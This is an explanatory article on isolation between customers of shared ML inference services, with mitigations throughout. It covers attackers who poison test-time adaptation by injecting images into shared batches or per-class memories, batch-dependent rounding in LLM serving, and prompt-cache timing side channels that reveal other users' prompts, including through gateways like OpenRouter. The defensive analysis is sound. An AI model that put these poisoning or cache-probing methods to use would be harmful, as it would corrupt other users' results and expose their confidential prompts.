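Separate scales and shifts give little protection if customers still share batch statistics. An attacker who distorts the statistics also distorts the activations that the service uses to calculate the victim's update. The damage can then persist in the victim's own parameters after the batch ends.

Each customer also needs a separate copy of some less obvious state, such as the Adam optimiser's running averages of past gradients and the running average of past predictions that EATA uses to filter out repetitive inputs. If customers shared the average of past predictions, an attacker could submit inputs that get predictions similar to the victim's, and the filter might then stop the model from learning from the victim's pictures.

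### Noisier statistics

A customer who no longer shares batches has fewer inputs to estimate statistics from. For $n$ independent inputs whose activations in a channel have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the batch mean is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The table also gives the typical error in the standard deviation, assuming the activations follow a bell curve, and how long a customer sending ten images a second takes to fill the batch.

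| Inputs in the batch | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the standard deviation | Time to fill the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 standard deviations | 5% | 20 seconds |
| 64 | 0.13 | 9% | 6.4 seconds |
| 10 | 0.32 | 22% | 1 second |

With ten inputs, chance alone moves the mean more than the attacker did in the earlier example, where a 5% share of the batch shifted it by 0.25. This noise doesn't push the victim towards a chosen label, but it can still cause mistakes.

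The formula is only a rough guide for image models. A convolutional network averages over positions as well as pictures, which reduces the noise, though less than it would if neighbouring positions didn't tend to be similar. But ten consecutive frames from one camera may hold little more information than one. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that more inputs don't help if nearly all of them come from one class, because the statistics then describe the class instead of the corruption.

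Separate batches therefore affect all three conditions in which Niu and colleagues found that adaptation can fail. Each customer's traffic probably contains fewer kinds of corruption than the combined traffic, which should help. But the batches are smaller, and those from a customer who mostly photographs shoes will have very unbalanced classes.

A running average for each customer would reduce the noise. If each new batch gets a weight of 20%, the average is about as precise as nine batches combined, so a customer with ten inputs per batch would have a standard error of about 0.11 instead of 0.32. The average adjusts more slowly when conditions change, but other customers' inputs don't affect it.

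### Storing something for each customer

Memory is a much smaller problem if the service adapts only the normalisation layers. ResNet-50, the network in many of the ImageNet-C experiments, has about 25.6 million parameters but only 26,560 channels with batch normalisation. Each of these has a mean, a variance, a scale and a shift. At four bytes per number, the storage comes to:

| Stored for each customer | One customer | 10,000 customers |
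|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.21 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Means, variances, scales and shifts | 0.42 MB | 4.2 GB |
| The same, with Adam's running averages | 0.85 MB | 8.5 GB |
| A full copy of the weights | 102 MB | 1 TB |
| A full copy and a CoTTA teacher | 204 MB | 2 TB |

With the smaller options, all customers share the same convolution weights, so the service could still run the convolutions on a mixed batch and apply each customer's own values only in the normalisation layers. This would keep much of the efficiency of batching without making anyone wait for a batch to fill. With full copies, each customer needs a separate pass through a different set of weights.

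### What resetting or not adapting costs in accuracy

The simplest way to avoid storing anything is not to adapt. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how much accuracy this loses on CIFAR-10-C, using a WideResNet-28-10 and batches of 200. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions.

| Corruption severity | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics only | TENT | EATA |
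|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 90.41% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 86.55% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 79.69% |

At the highest severity, accuracy is at least 23 percentage points lower without adaptation. Averaged over all severities, adaptation raised accuracy by 26 to 28 points on noisy pictures but only about five on pictures with weather effects. It reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original model already handled well. An operator who serves customers separately could therefore turn adaptation off for those with clean pictures and keep it on for the rest.

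Recomputing the statistics provided more than nine-tenths of TENT's average gain, and it carries no weights from one batch to the next. So an operator who gives customers their own batches and resets everything afterwards would lose only one or two points compared with TENT on this test set. The loss can be larger on harder test sets. In TENT's original results on ImageNet-C, the weight updates cut the error by about six more points.

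All these figures are for batches of 200, which many customers couldn't fill. When Guha Majumdar and Saha tried batches of 32, 128 and 512, recomputed statistics and EATA became steadily more accurate as the batches grew, but TENT's accuracy didn't rise consistently. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports that competing methods lost substantial accuracy with small batches on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C and only stabilised above 64 inputs. The paper's own method was insensitive to batch size.

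### Adapting to one input at a time

Wu and colleagues associated single-input methods with lower accuracy in 2023, but a more recent result makes this less clear-cut. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, of 43.53% with one input per batch and 43.59% with 64. The method therefore loses almost no accuracy with single inputs, but it also doesn't gain much from adapting, since the model reached 41.83% without adaptation.

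Hwang and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 and processing one image at a time. Before any test images arrive, their method, OriTTA, uses the original classifier to work out where each class's features should lie. It then moves new images' features towards those positions, without needing batch statistics. The table gives accuracy when the methods dealt with each corruption separately and the classes came in random order.

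| Method | Brightness | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 69.80% | 1.48% | 24.11% |
| EATA | 69.40% | 45.55% | 38.22% |
| SAR | 71.95% | 33.60% | 35.89% |
| DeYO | 73.19% | 18.88% | 42.89% |
| OriTTA | 72.80% | 59.04% | 49.59% |

TENT worked about as well as the other methods on altered brightness but collapsed on fog. Collapse also depended partly on chance. Across 100 runs on fog, recent methods collapsed up to two-thirds of the time, while OriTTA never did.

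However, these methods carry their weights from one image to the next, so an attacker can still affect later customers who share the model. OriTTA also stores one image for each class the model predicts and regularly trains on the stored images. If the model is confident enough about a new image, that image replaces the stored one for its class. An ImageNet model has 1,000 classes, so an attacker with 1,000 suitable pictures could in principle replace every stored image.

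Giving each customer a separate memory would stop one customer's inputs from affecting another's results, but it would take more storage than you might expect. A thousand uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel images take up about 150 MB, more than a full copy of ResNet-50. Resetting everything after each image would also work, but OriTTA's accuracy could then be much lower than in the table.

### When the attacker uses the victim's account

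Separating accounts protects a customer only if the attacker uses a different account. For example, a photo-sharing site might send all its users' uploads to a classification service through a single account. The service would treat the site as one customer and put an attacker's pictures in the same batches as other users' pictures.

Wu and colleagues' original scenario is close to this. One victim adapts a model to their own batch of data, and the attacker uploads malicious images into that batch. Giving the victim a private batch or a private copy of the model would not stop the attack.

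Separation can even make this attack easier. Suppose a service handles 10,000 images a second in batches of 200. The photo site sends 1,000 of those images, including 100 that an attacker uploaded to the site. If the service mixes all its traffic, the attacker supplies 1% of the images, and only about one batch in 25,000 will contain ten or more of them. If the site has its own batches, the attacker supplies 10% of the images, and over 99% of batches will contain ten or more of the attacker's images.

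The site could tell the service which user uploaded each picture, so that the service could batch each user's pictures separately. But most users upload only a few pictures at a time, so the batches would be very small. It would be safer to adapt to each picture alone and then reset the model, or not to adapt at all. Neither option helps when the attacker's content is inside the victim's own picture, such as a sticker on a sign that the victim's camera photographs, but resetting would at least stop the sticker from affecting later pictures.

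### Rounding that depends on the batch

Language-model services with fixed weights usually have none of the three routes, but their answers can still vary slightly with the size of the batch. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

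Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that the order in which inference software adds numbers often depends on the batch size. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several processor cores to keep them busy. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself.

These tiny differences can change the text a model produces. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with the model set to choose the most likely token each time, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

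The remedy is *batch-invariant computation*, in which the software adds each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the change, 55 seconds with it, and 42 seconds with both the change and an improved attention routine.

The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang work this way, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per output token as the standard settings. According to *LLM-42* (2026), if one request requires determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower calculations, which cut throughput by 56% in its example. One customer's request for isolation can therefore slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use such modes for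 debugging and verification.

More recent work has greatly reduced the slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, but that the serving program switches between routines depending on the batch. Their system fixes the values that determine which routine runs, and it took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, and it added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's latency in tests with batches of four. *CoRun* also fixes the batch's shape, using padding.

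Whether a customer needs separate serving depends on what they use the answers for. In Xin and colleagues' tests, changing only the load altered SGLang's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). That matters to someone who needs reproducible results. An attacker would find it hard to exploit, because they can change the load but have little control over how that affects the rounding. They would probably need a prompt on which two answers are almost tied.

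Batch-invariant computation also doesn't remove the dependence between customers when the model itself makes an output depend on other inputs in the batch. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, which isn't true with batch statistics, limited expert capacity or one rounding scale for the whole batch. Foerster and colleagues note that rounding scales fixed in advance from calibration data, the default in some of TensorRT-LLM's modes, also avoid the leak between customers.

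### Faster replies from a shared cache

A language-model service's response times can also reveal something about other customers' prompts. Many services use *prompt caching*, which stores the intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later reply usually starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and, if the reply starts quickly, infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

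Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a long random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another, and compared the response times with those for completely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and seven of those shared at least one cache between all customers.

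Reading an unknown prompt this way is much harder than confirming a guess. To recover a prompt token by token, an attacker would need to detect one additional cached token, which Gu and colleagues couldn't do reliably. Measurements are also hard to repeat because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and makes the next reply fast. The signal was clear for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but disappeared for very short ones. An attacker might therefore confirm that someone submitted a particular long document, but would struggle to read a private message.

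Caching mainly threatens confidentiality, but it can also affect results. With OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, Gu and colleagues found that fast replies often contained slightly different numbers from slow ones. They suspect that the service stored cached values with less precision. Customers shared that cache at the time, so one customer's earlier request could in principle slightly change another's result, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

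Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed the shared cache for its embedding model before the paper came out. Later tests suggest that direct access has become safer. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the services directly. Fireworks had been one of the seven providers with a global cache in 2024.

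The sharing returned when Fahey sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers through one account. OpenRouter used its own credentials with each provider, so the provider treated all OpenRouter customers as one organisation and let them share a cache. With Groq, every reply that reported cached tokens showed that the prompt had reused another customer's cached text. With Fireworks, the difference in timing was clear. The evidence for OpenAI was weaker, since only 4.8% of requests reused text and timing did not differ significantly.

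Keeping a separate cache for each user prevents this leak. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the speed benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. For gateways, Fahey suggests passing an identifier for each user to the provider, which would have to keep the caches separate. Customers can also give OpenRouter their own credentials for a provider, and when Fahey did this, sharing between accounts no longer showed up in the tests.
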